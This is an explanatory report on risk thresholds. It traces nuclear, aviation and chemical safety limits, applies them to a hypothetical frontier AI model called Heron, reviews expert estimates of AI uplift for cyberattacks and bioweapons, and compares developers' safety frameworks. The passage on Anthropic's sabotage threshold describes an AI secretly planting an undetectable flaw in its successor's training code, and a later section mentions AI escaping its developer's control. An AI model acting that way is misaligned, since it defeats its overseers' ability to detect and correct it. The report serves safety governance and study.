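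White takes the derivation from a 2007 staff study, but the NRC had already proposed the 1 in 10,000 limit on core melting in 1982, and its advisers had suggested the same figure in 1980. In 1981 an industry group defended that figure on different grounds, arguing that an accident as serious as Three Mile Island should happen no more than about once in several decades across all the reactors then expected. The calculation is therefore better evidence that the limit is strict enough than of how the limit was chosen.

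A limit of one serious early release of radioactive material every 100,000 years may be far stricter than the health goals require. EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, cites a later estimate for one plant that such a release would give a neighbour a 1.5 in a million chance of early death. At one release every 100,000 years, the neighbour's yearly risk would be 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹, about 33,000 times lower than the goal.

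Estimates of how often reactor cores will fail can also be unreliable. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of nuclear regulation, compared Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. Watts Bar's estimated chance of an accident was once about 13 times Sequoyah's, but fell to twice Sequoyah's after some recalculation.

Uncertainty of this kind led the NRC to decide in 1990 that its numerical goals should not become licensing requirements. Its staff tried to change that in a 2023 draft of Part 53, a set of rules for advanced reactors, but the commissioners refused. The NRC (2026) issued the final rules in March 2026. The Breakthrough Institute complains in *Part 53* that they still contain no single standard of what is "safe enough".

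### As low as reasonably practicable

A single limit gives a company little reason to make a plant safer once the plant meets it. British regulators therefore use two limits and require companies whose risk falls between them to keep reducing it. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, developed this scheme for nuclear power and extended it to other industries. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) is the main account of the scheme.

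HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* covers sites that could have major chemical accidents. It treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as intolerable for a member of the public, and calls for action at that level "almost irrespective of cost". A risk below 1 in 1,000,000 a year is broadly acceptable, and following up-to-date codes and good practice may be enough. Between these limits, a company has to show that it has made the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

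The legal test goes back to a 1949 case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, about a miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed. An employer can refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. A cost somewhat higher than the benefit is not enough.

Suppose 200 people live beside a chemical plant, and each has a 1 in 50,000 chance a year of dying in an accident there. A second shut-off valve would halve that risk and last 25 years:

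200 × (1 ÷ 50,000) × 0.5 × 25 = 0.05 deaths prevented

If preventing one death is worth £2 million, the valve is worth £100,000. At £60,000, the company has to fit it. At £250,000, the valve would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the company would probably still have to pay, because 2.5 times the benefit is hardly a gross disproportion. At £3 million, it could refuse. HSE has no fixed ratio for the cases in between. Evidence to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor in the 1980s suggested a ratio of 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

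The British upper limit is 200 times the US goal for accidental deaths, but the two serve different purposes, so the gap alone does not show that British regulation is laxer. A British company that has just met the upper limit must still pay for every further improvement that passes the cost test, and must do more as safety equipment gets cheaper. The NRC has treated its goals as the level beyond which more regulation is not warranted.

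### When many people die at once

All these nuclear limits concern the risk to one person. A neighbour's chance of dying may be one in a million whether a plant has ten neighbours or a million, but an accident near the larger population could be a national disaster. The NRC's advisers noted in 1985 that even its cancer goal, which refers to the surrounding population, was a goal for individuals, because it did not depend on how many people an accident affects.

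Engineers set limits on disasters using a frequency–fatality curve, or F–N curve. It plots F, how often per year an accident kills N or more people, against N. F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority suggested a forerunner in 1967 that measured an accident by how much radioactive iodine it released.

Suppose a plant could have a fire that kills one person once in 1,000 years, an explosion that kills 10 once in 10,000 years, and a toxic leak that kills 100 once in a million years. The frequency of accidents that kill 10 or more is the explosion's frequency plus the leak's. Plotting this total for each number of deaths gives the plant's curve, which has to stay below a line chosen by the regulator. HSE has fixed one point: an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. Analysts often extend this into a line on which accidents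 that kill ten times as many people must be ten times as rare. Under Dutch guide values, they must be a hundred times as rare.

| Deaths | This plant | Line through HSE's point | Dutch guide value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | About once in 10,000 years | Once in 1,000 years | Once in 100,000 years |
| 100 or more | Once in 1 million years | Once in 10,000 years | Once in 10 million years |

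The plant easily passes the line based on HSE's point, yet it exceeds the Dutch values about tenfold.

In 1980, the NRC's advisers proposed a milder way of giving extra weight to large accidents. They would have raised the number of early deaths in each accident to the power of 1.2. One accident killing 1,000 people would then have counted as about 4,000 deaths, while 1,000 accidents killing one person each would have counted as 1,000. The NRC left this weighting out of its final goals.

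One reason to give disasters extra weight is that they do harm beyond the deaths they cause. They can overwhelm hospitals and destroy the communities that would have looked after survivors. The NRC acknowledged in 1986 that severe core damage could also erode public confidence in nuclear power. Another reason is that estimates for the rarest accidents tend to be the least reliable, so a stricter limit leaves more room for error.

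The objection to giving extra weight to accidents that kill many people is that a death matters just as much when nobody else dies. Money spent preventing a rare disaster may save fewer lives than the same money spent on ordinary accidents. It might be more honest to count a disaster's other damage directly, such as contaminated land and lost property, but the NRC's goals leave it out. NRC staff returned to the question after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and the Commission chose to update its cost-benefit guidance without adding a goal.

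### Where the acceptable levels come from

The aviation limit is based on the accident rate of the 1960s, and the US nuclear goals are based on everyday risks of death in the 1970s. Both methods assume that people had, in some sense, accepted those risks.

In "Social Benefit versus Technological Risk", a 1969 paper in *Science*, the American engineer Chauncey Starr made the classic argument that accident statistics show what risks people will accept. He thought society finds a roughly acceptable balance between an activity's risks and benefits by trial and error. He compared deaths per hour of exposure with the money people spent on an activity or earned from it, and concluded that they accept risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones. He also found that the acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, which would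 mean that a technology twice as useful could be eight times as dangerous. In 1981, according to the NRC, Starr proposed an upper limit on the risk from nuclear plants of about 1 in 10,000 a year per person, because people normally accept risks of that size in daily life.

In a 1978 study, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Paul Slovic and their colleagues challenged the inference that people find the risks they tolerate acceptable. They asked 76 people in Eugene, Oregon, about 30 activities and technologies, including swimming and nuclear power, and the participants judged most of them too risky as they stood. People may put up with a risk because they have never heard of it or cannot afford to avoid it. A family that lives beside a refinery because the rent is low has not consented to the danger in the way a skier has.

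The family may also get very little in return. If the refinery's profits go to shareholders in another city, the total benefit can exceed the total harm while the people next door bear most of the harm. In their 1981 book *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff and colleagues argued that people choose among options, each with its own risks and benefits, and that no level of risk is acceptable in itself. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of death might be acceptable for a vaccine but not for a food colouring that the manufacturer could leave out.

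This is a convincing case against inferring consent from accident statistics, but it does not give regulators another number to use. Asking people directly is also difficult because their answers depend on how the question is worded. Regulators have dealt with some of the unfairness in other ways. Koessler and colleagues note that US oil and gas facilities face stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. HSE consulted the public on its scheme and received over 150 responses, many from groups of interested parties. The consultation gave critics a chance to dispute the limits, but it did not establish the consent of everyone who lives near a chemical plant.

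### What made the numbers usable

Aviation and nuclear regulators could use these numbers because they had ways to check designs against them. Manufacturers had records of how often pumps, valves and computers failed. Designs stayed much the same for years, so a careful analysis remained useful. Regulators could also demand drawings and test results, although aviation authorities delegate some of the inspection to manufacturers. The numbers become less reliable when designs change. White warns that experience with large water-cooled reactors may be of limited use for new types, and the NRC's limit on core damage relies on data from one large water-cooled reactor.

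The numbers also cover accidents better than attacks. The NRC left sabotage out of its safety goals in 1983 because it had no basis for measuring the risk. Heron's two analysts had the same trouble when they disagreed about the chance of an attempt.

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD brought people from the nuclear and aviation industries together with AI developers and researchers. An OECD article about the meeting, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, reports that some participants saw obstacles to copying the older industries: AI systems are new and keep changing, there is little data on past incidents, and general-purpose systems have so many uses that their risks are hard to estimate. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people started discussing thresholds for it.

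The history partly supports them. Farmer made his proposal in 1967, eight years before a major US study provided a method for calculating the risks of the country's main type of reactor, and 19 years before the NRC adopted its goals. Early proposals gave engineers something to work towards. In the meantime, regulators kept people safe by requiring strong containment buildings and favouring sites away from cities, rather than by relying on those proposals. These measures would protect people even if the risk estimates were badly wrong.

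## How can a threshold for AI be worked out?

Heron's developer has no failure records like those aircraft makers keep, but it can still set a limit on computation, ability or risk itself. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that these limits serve different purposes, because the quantities closest to actual harm are also the hardest to measure.

| | Compute threshold | Capability threshold | Risk threshold |
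|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Operations used in training | What the model can do | How likely a harm of a given size may be |
| Example for Heron | 10²⁵ operations | Doubles a novice's chance of making a dangerous virus | One extra expected death a year |
| What the developer needs to know | The training plan | Test results | Test results, plus estimates of attackers, safeguards and damage |
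| What it can decide | Whether the model needs closer study | Whether to add safeguards or pause | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and where to put the capability threshold |
| Main weakness | Says little about ability | Ignores how many people would misuse the model | Rests on unreliable estimates |

A developer could use all of them on one model. Heron's training compute would trigger the full set of tests, its biology results would trigger a filter and tighter security, and an estimate of the residual risk would help the company judge whether the filter was good enough.

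In 2024 Koessler and colleagues found that companies setting capability thresholds mostly asked whether an ability could lead to a catastrophe, and paid much less attention to how likely that was. A threshold chosen this way can be too strict if few people want to cause the harm or society has good defences against it. It can be too loose if many people would try.

### From a tolerable risk to a trigger

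Koessler and colleagues propose starting with a harm and working back to the model's abilities. A regulator or company first decides how much risk of that harm is tolerable. Analysts then model the ways an ability could lead to the harm and look for the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold. Heron's testers can then check for the ability without estimating the risk every time. US nuclear regulators did something similar when they turned a limit on deaths into a limit on reactor core damage.

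A limit means little until somebody defines what counts towards it. US rocket regulators, for instance, used to allow a risk of 30 in a million each from debris, toxic gas and blast at launch. They replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, nearly the same total. Heron's developer would also have to choose a period for measuring the risk. Twelve months suits a company's planning, but a group might spend several years making a biological weapon. The developer would also have to decide how directly Heron must contribute to a harm for that harm to count. The limit might include an attack by one of Heron's users but leave out harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI.

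Suppose five groups a year try to cause an epidemic, and without AI each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding. The expected number of successes is then 5 × 0.0001, or 0.0005 a year. A regulator allows the AI system Heron to add at most another 0.0005. If Heron has no safeguards, it stays within that limit only if it no more than doubles each group's chance, to 2 in 10,000.

Suppose safeguards remove 90 per cent of the help. Only a tenth of the added risk gets through, so the unprotected model could add ten times as much, or 0.005 expected successes, before the protected one reached the limit. Added to the original 0.0005, that makes 0.0055, which is eleven times the starting figure. In general:

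largest permitted multiple = 1 + limit ÷ (attempts × starting chance × share of the help that gets past the safeguards)

Few groups have ever tried such an attack, so the starting chance could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If it is really 1 in 1,000, the permitted multiples shrink a great deal:

| Starting chance | Without safeguards | With safeguards that remove 90 per cent of the help |
|---|---|---|
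| 1 in 10,000 | 2 times | 11 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 times | 2 times |

Heron is allowed to help less when attackers are already more competent, because doubling a larger chance of success adds more successful attacks. Suppose the developer believes the first row and releases a protected model that, without its safeguards, would multiply an attacker's chance by eleven. If the second row is true, the release adds 0.005 expected successes a year, ten times the limit, even though every test was accurate and the safeguards worked as planned.

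The permitted multiple also depends on the other inputs. In the first row, it falls from eleven to six if the safeguards remove 80 per cent of the help instead of 90. The calculation also assumes that Heron does not change the number of attempts. If news about AI and biology prompted five more groups to try, their attempts would use up the whole allowance even if Heron gave them no useful help.

A very low threshold can also be impossible to test. Suppose 5 per cent of novices complete a laboratory task without Heron. By the usual statistical formula, a trial would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 10 per cent, and about 31,000 in each group for a rise to 5.5 per cent. A developer that cannot estimate the starting chance precisely should therefore run the calculation over the whole plausible range and set the threshold near the cautious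 end. No affordable trial could show that an unprotected Heron was below a threshold that low, so the case for release would depend almost entirely on the safeguards.

### Estimating the harm from cyberattacks

SaferAI, a research organisation, has tried to replace invented inputs with expert estimates, beginning with one step of one attack. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal gang was to get working malware onto a large company's systems after tricking an employee into letting it in. Professional forecasters had put the chance at 25 per cent without AI. The experts looked at five exercises from Cybench, a set of hacking problems, and estimated the gang's chance if each in turn was the hardest its AI model could solve. The fastest human teams had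 taken between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve these exercises.

They put the chance at 30 to 35 per cent with the models of the time, and at 40 to 65 per cent with a model that could solve the hardest problems. Only seven people answered every question, the researchers discarded the answers of two who had misread the question, and the rest disagreed widely. By July 2026, models could solve about 93 per cent of the problems in the Cybench test, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). The experts' higher estimates are therefore the relevant ones now, and Cybench can no longer distinguish between leading models.

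SaferAI went on to model whole attacks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps:

1. Choose attacks that represent the danger well, by attacker, target and method.
2. Break each attack into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage.
3. Estimate all of these without AI.
4. Choose test scores that indicate how much a model could help.
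5. Ask experts how each score would change each estimate.
6. Combine the answers into a yearly loss.

The experts give a best guess and a range for every quantity. A computer repeatedly draws a value from each range and multiplies the values, which produces a spread of possible losses. The chances of success at each successive stage are multiplied, as in the reactor calculations. If an attacker can use either of two routes, the attack fails only if both routes fail. For example, if a fake email works 30 per cent of the time and a software flaw works 20 per cent of the time, the chance of getting in is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 44 per cent.

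Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. In seven, AI from late 2025 raised the expected losses, in some cases mainly by drawing in more attackers and in others by making attacks more likely to succeed or more damaging.

Human experts estimated the risk for only one of the nine attacks, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. The researchers approached 43 people, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, and then revise them after a discussion. For the other attacks, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five experts with different backgrounds. The model also made estimates for the ransomware attack, where the humans expected much larger increases in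 risk than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large.

For two of the nine attacks, the estimated harm was lower with AI than without it, partly because the simulated experts' ranges were narrower than those in the estimates without AI and left out some of the rare, very large losses. The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions. The figures are still useful in an argument because a critic can point to an input that looks wrong and calculate how much it affects the result.

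Anterola and colleagues compared an estimate of this kind with a limit. They started from worldwide cybercrime losses of about $500 billion a year, though the true figure could plausibly be between $100 billion and $1 trillion. They measured capability with a test in which a model attacks a simulated company network in 32 steps. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in six out of ten attempts. They estimated that giving the general public access to a model that capable would add $67.9 billion a year in expected harm. Their limit was $1 billion, the damage at which California's frontier AI law treats a single incident as catastrophic. To bring expected harm below that limit, safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5 per cent of what public access gives them.

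The comparison is loose because most of the $67.9 billion comes from many small frauds and infections rather than any single disaster. The estimate also leaves out any help the same model could give defenders. If defenders cancelled out all the extra phishing and ordinary malware, about $18 billion would remain. But the researchers chose the attack volumes and the safeguards' effects themselves, and different choices could change the result for a model with restricted access.

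Their proposed trigger, which does not use the dollar figure, would require a developer to strengthen its safeguards once tests showed that a model could complete the whole 32-step attack even occasionally, within a fixed computing budget. No model had done so before 2026, which makes the threshold easy to recognise and hard to dispute. The researchers chose this capability threshold because models' abilities visibly changed there, but they did not show that the risk becomes intolerable at that point.

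### Estimating the chance of an epidemic

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to support a numerical threshold. Planning an attack requires mainly information, but making and spreading a pathogen requires materials and practical skill. Suppose a group has a 20 per cent chance of forming a sound plan and a 1 per cent chance of carrying it out, which gives an overall chance of 1 in 500. A model that made the plan perfect would raise the overall chance only to 1 in 100. To raise it further, the model would have to help with laboratory work, and researchers have far fewer tests for that kind of help.

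Other researchers have asked forecasters directly about the final outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Participants estimated how likely it was that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, and how specific advances in AI would change that likelihood.

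The median expert first put the annual risk at 0.3 per cent. If AI matched the best team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments, the estimate rose to 1.5 per cent. Since each epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, that increase amounts to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. The experts also thought safeguards could remove most of the extra risk. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus, they put the risk at 1.25 per cent. That estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies protected their models against users who try to get round the safeguards and the law required firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

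Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. A developer that had accepted the experts' figures would have had to treat the risk as five times higher about five years earlier than most participants expected.

A later laboratory trial made that increase look less certain. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use only the internet, while others also had AI models from the summer of 2025, including some without biological safeguards. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict the results, as they report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecaster expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group to finish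 all three tasks. The actual figures were 6.6 per cent and 5.2 per cent. People chosen for their forecasting record made the best predictions, and virologists made the worst.

The trial is good evidence that a high score on a troubleshooting test does not necessarily mean large gains for beginners in the lab. But it cannot rule out a smaller effect. With about 75 people in each group, it would reliably have detected only roughly a tripling of the success rate, and the invented regulator above would not allow an unprotected Heron to more than double that rate. The models were also more than a year old by late 2026.

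After seeing the trial's results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the yearly risk of a large outbreak from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Their earlier disagreement is more striking, with a quarter of them having put the risk at 0.005 per cent or less and a quarter at 1 per cent or more, a 200-fold gap. Their estimates moved much closer together after they saw the results and one another's forecasts.

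*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates how many deaths an AI capability could cause. Suppose AI enabled an extra 10 per cent of science graduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. The yearly chance that a lone attacker would cause an epidemic might then rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, which would mean 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. These figures imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. If the average were 100,000 instead, the same model would give 850 additional expected deaths a year.

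### Should these estimates decide anything yet?

One argument for risk thresholds is that they let a company hold different dangers to the same standard. Suppose Heron's biology threshold in effect allows one expected death a year, and its hacking threshold, written by another team, allows 50. People will probably miss the gap if both thresholds describe abilities, but it is obvious when they are stated in expected deaths, and the company can then move money and staff to the neglected danger. Koessler and colleagues concede that a company could get the same benefit by comparing risk estimates without setting any limit. The comparison is also only as good as the weaker estimate, which is currently the one for biology.

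The case for committing in advance is stronger. A company that has announced a launch date will be tempted to judge the remaining risk acceptable. If it has already published a limit of one expected death a year, it at least has to explain itself when the estimate is five. A published limit also leaves the company free to find better or cheaper safeguards, whereas a rule that names particular safeguards may soon be out of date.

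But the pressure may move to the estimate. Heron's second analyst got the risk below the limit by assuming that an attempt was less likely. She did so in good faith, but an executive in a hurry could do the same. Koessler and colleagues suggest bringing in outside assessors and having different people estimate each step, so that nobody can easily steer the total. A regulator could also check the company's estimate or make its own. These measures would help, but an outsider who depends on the company for every input could still arrive at the company's estimate.

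The most serious objection is that nobody can estimate these risks well. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the best method. The EU's code of practice tells developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling but doesn't define the term. General-purpose models also have too many uses for anyone to list every way they might fail, and their errors can look like good answers.

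Defenders of risk thresholds can reply that a capability threshold depends on the same guesses but leaves them unstated. A company that adds safeguards when a model gives novices "significant" help has implicitly guessed how many novices would try and how often they would succeed. Writing the guesses down lets others correct them. Analysts can also give their estimates in broad bands, each covering a factor of ten or so, to avoid suggesting more precision than they have.

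Koessler and colleagues recommend that, for now, risk estimates should inform decisions but not determine them. Companies would use the estimates to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on capability tests. If a risk estimate still exceeded the limit, the company might have to tell its board or a regulator, or run further tests, before going ahead. When informed people differ 200-fold about the chance of an epidemic, the result of a strict rule would depend mostly on who picked the forecasters. Common cybercrimes cause losses every year, so analysts can check their predictions, and a stricter rule may become reasonable sooner.

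### Compared with what?

A limit can apply to absolute risk, which is all the risk in a category, or to marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to a chosen baseline. Criminals broke into computers long before AI, so it makes little sense to attribute every attack to Heron. But the risk of an accident in which Heron escapes its developer's control would be zero without advanced AI.

The increase should be measured as a number of harms, not as a percentage. If Heron increases a crime that has 100,000 victims a year by 5 per cent, that adds 5,000 victims a year. If it increases a crime that has 100 victims a year by 50 per cent, that adds 50.

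Developers disagree about the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues list comparisons with human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent comparison between two models, in which novices had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a historical influenza virus using either Beam or Kimi K3. The developer treated the result as one input into its assessment of Beam's marginal biological risk. It concluded that neither model gave novices material help, but the small sample and significant outlier it reported make that conclusion rather weak. If every participant used one of the two models, the comparison also can't measure how much either model helps compared with having no AI.

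The choice of baseline can decide the result. Suppose that Heron's developer and one rival take turns to release a model, and that each new model raises the expected number of successful attacks by 15 per cent over the last one. The figure without AI is 0.0005 a year, as before, and the most any model may add is another 0.0005. The tenth release brings the total to about 0.0020:

| Baseline for the tenth model | Expected successes a year at that baseline | Added by the tenth model | Result |
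|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | Three times the limit |
| The developer's own previous model | 0.0015 | 0.00049 | Just within the limit |
| The rival's latest model | 0.0018 | 0.00026 | About half the limit |

The total passed the limit at the fifth release when measured against the world without AI. But each model added less than 0.0005 to the previous model's total, so a developer that always used the latest rival as its baseline would never have had to stop. Ziosi and colleagues call this gradual build-up of risk a "boiling frog" dynamic.

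Comparing a model with its rivals can be reasonable. If an equally capable model is already free to download, keeping Heron off the market may prevent very little harm. But companies can then use each other's recklessness to justify their own. A fixed baseline avoids this, though it becomes harder to use each year because analysts have to imagine the present without the earlier models. It is probably best to report both figures and apply the limit to the total risk added since a fixed date. Some developers' rules let them respond to what rivals release.

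### How high should the limit be, and who should choose it?

Other industries don't share a single threshold that AI could copy. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Limits on the risk to one person also work badly for a technology that reaches everyone. The 12,000 extra deaths a year in the bioterrorism estimate, spread over 8 billion people, amount to a yearly risk of about 1.5 in a million per person, which is barely above the level that Britain's workplace regulator calls broadly acceptable.

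The alternative is to weigh the harm against the benefits. Shipping regulators have done this by using company revenue as the measure of benefit. They worked out aviation's revenue for each death it causes and applied the same ratio to ships. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits. If Heron helps a university find a new antibiotic, Heron's developer may earn a few hundred dollars in fees while the drug saves thousands of lives.

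Comparing a model's release with doing nothing can also make almost any limit on harm look acceptable. Suppose that over a year Heron would save 300 lives through medical research and add 5 expected deaths through misuse, for a net 295 lives saved. Checking the identity of users who ask about dangerous viruses would slow some of the research, reducing the lives saved to 298, but it would also cut the expected deaths to 1, for a net 297. A limit of five deaths would permit release without the checks, which is the worse choice even though its benefits far exceed its harm.

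These calculations treat every death alike and assume that somebody can estimate the benefits. Ziosi and colleagues warn that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to dangerous and highly uncertain decisions because it doesn't handle public goods well, or harms that nobody can quantify. The people choosing the limit also have to decide whether they would rather risk blocking a harmless model with a strict limit or letting through a model that causes an epidemic with a loose one. Since a company can release a blocked model later but nobody can undo an epidemic, there is a good case for extra caution about the most severe harms.

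Whatever the answer, whoever sets the limit should take the benefits into account at that point. If a company can bring them up again after an estimate exceeds the limit, the limit no longer binds it.

Koessler and colleagues think regulators have a better claim than companies to choose the level, because most of the possible victims are neither the company's customers nor its shareholders. Governments have the same problem to a lesser degree, since an epidemic that started with Heron could kill people in countries that had no part in the decision and got little benefit from the model.

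For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues invited 379 experts in autumn 2024 to respond to 98 statements, and 166 responded to at least some of them. The survey was part of a project by researchers at Oxford and elsewhere and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify and governments could enforce, and they worried that companies would stay below them by underestimating risks, deliberately or not. They did not agree on how to justify any particular threshold, and some doubted that thresholds were the right tool.

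The sample consisted largely of people already involved in AI policy, and the researchers acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. They also held a public consultation. An open consultation can bring out objections that experts missed, but it can't measure what the public would accept, because people choose whether to respond. A randomly selected panel from several countries would be a better test of that. Its members could compare actual options, such as releasing Heron now or six months later with stronger safeguards, and see how much the estimates for each one disagree.

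## What thresholds do AI developers use now?

The largest AI developers set their limits mainly by what a model can do, and they describe those abilities in words. Each company publishes its limits in a safety framework, also called a frontier safety policy. These frameworks change often. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, and Google DeepMind and Meta each published a new one in April. OpenAI still bases its decisions on its April 2025 framework, though in May 2026 it added a separate document to show how it meets Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026).

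### Anthropic's four thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. The second covers new weapons whose effects could be at least as bad as those of COVID-19. Anthropic thinks the main barrier to making one is a shortage of experts, of whom there may be only hundreds worldwide. A model crosses this threshold if a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities could use it in place of such an expert.

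The third threshold covers sabotage by the AI system. It applies when people rely heavily on a system with wide access to sensitive assets, and the system is good enough at acting alone and hiding its actions that it could plausibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely. For example, Heron might write most of the code that trains its successor and be able to plant a flaw that nobody would find. This threshold depends on how people use Heron as well as on its abilities, so the developer could cross it by giving the same model more access.

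The fourth threshold covers automated research. None of the four covers cyberattacks, although Anthropic's own proposal for a US law would require developers to test for that risk.

### Replacing the researchers, or doubling the pace

The research threshold covers AI that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier teams in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons, where rapid progress could upset the balance of power between countries. For now, Anthropic tests for this ability only in AI research, because models are probably strongest in that field, their abilities are easier to assess there, and faster AI progress could soon bring on the other dangers.

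A model can cross this threshold in two ways. The first is by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. If 1,000 researchers cost $800 million a year, models that could do all their work for $4 billion or less would qualify. Allowing for higher costs is sensible because a model that does the work expensively today may do it cheaply next year. But replacing all the researchers is a demanding condition. If models did 95 per cent of the work and 50 people did the rest, the models would not meet it, even if research had become much faster.

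The second way is meant to catch that case. A model crosses the threshold if the pace of AI progress doubles, automation is plausibly a major cause, and the trend seems likely to speed up progress even more. Anthropic compares the pace with the rate it would otherwise expect and with the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research.

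Anthropic gives an example of what doubling means. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computation and their methods become three times as efficient. Together these have the same effect as a ninefold increase in computation:

3 × 3 = 9

Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one. Because each year's gain multiplies the last, the result is:

9 × 9 = 81

An 18-fold gain may sound like double, but it would be only about 1.3 times the normal pace.

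The 81-fold figure is harder to reach than it looks, because AI can probably speed up research on methods more easily than it can build data centres. If computation still grew only threefold, methods would have to become 27 times as efficient in one year, which is three normal years of progress (3 × 3 × 3). If AI only doubled the pace of improvement in methods, the total gain would be 27-fold (3 × 9), or 1.5 times the normal pace. On these numbers, Anthropic's models could double the speed of its research on methods without crossing the threshold.

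The July 2026 revision also covers AI tools that only offset a slowdown. If a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress but AI tools made up the difference, Anthropic would not treat the threshold as crossed, however much the tools contributed, because the trend might simply continue at the same pace. The company wants this threshold to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". One drawback of the July rule is that a company could come to depend on AI for most of its research while the measured pace of progress did not change. The sabotage threshold would then probably matter more.

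### High and Critical at OpenAI

OpenAI sets two levels in each of the three domains it tracks. At High, a model significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI requires safeguards before release. At Critical, a model could create a new kind of danger, and OpenAI requires safeguards even during development.

| Domain | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
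| Cyberattack | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems by itself, or invents and carries out new attacks from a broad instruction |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

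OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) repeats the 2025 definition of the Critical level for cyberattack, so that definition was still in force in August 2026. A month later, GPT-6 Astra became the first OpenAI model to reach that level, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026).

OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement requires progress at five times the pace of 2024, whereas Anthropic's threshold requires only twice the normal pace. With Anthropic's example figures, a fivefold pace would mean five ninefold gains in one year, or a factor of about 59,000. The comparison is rough because the two companies measure progress differently, but AI research could reach Anthropic's threshold long before OpenAI's Critical level. OpenAI's High level comes much earlier than either, but for self-improvement it automatically triggers only tighter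 security.

### Critical and tracked levels at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, uses "critical capability levels" as its thresholds. To set one, the company works out the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then identifies the minimum abilities the model would need to do so. The framework has levels for weapons (including nuclear and radiological ones), cyberattack, AI research and harmful manipulation.

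Google DeepMind has a manipulation level, which it describes as exploratory. A model reaches this level by systematically and substantially changing what people believe and do in high-stakes situations, enough to cause severe harm. The level covers much of what OpenAI dropped when it removed persuasion from its framework.

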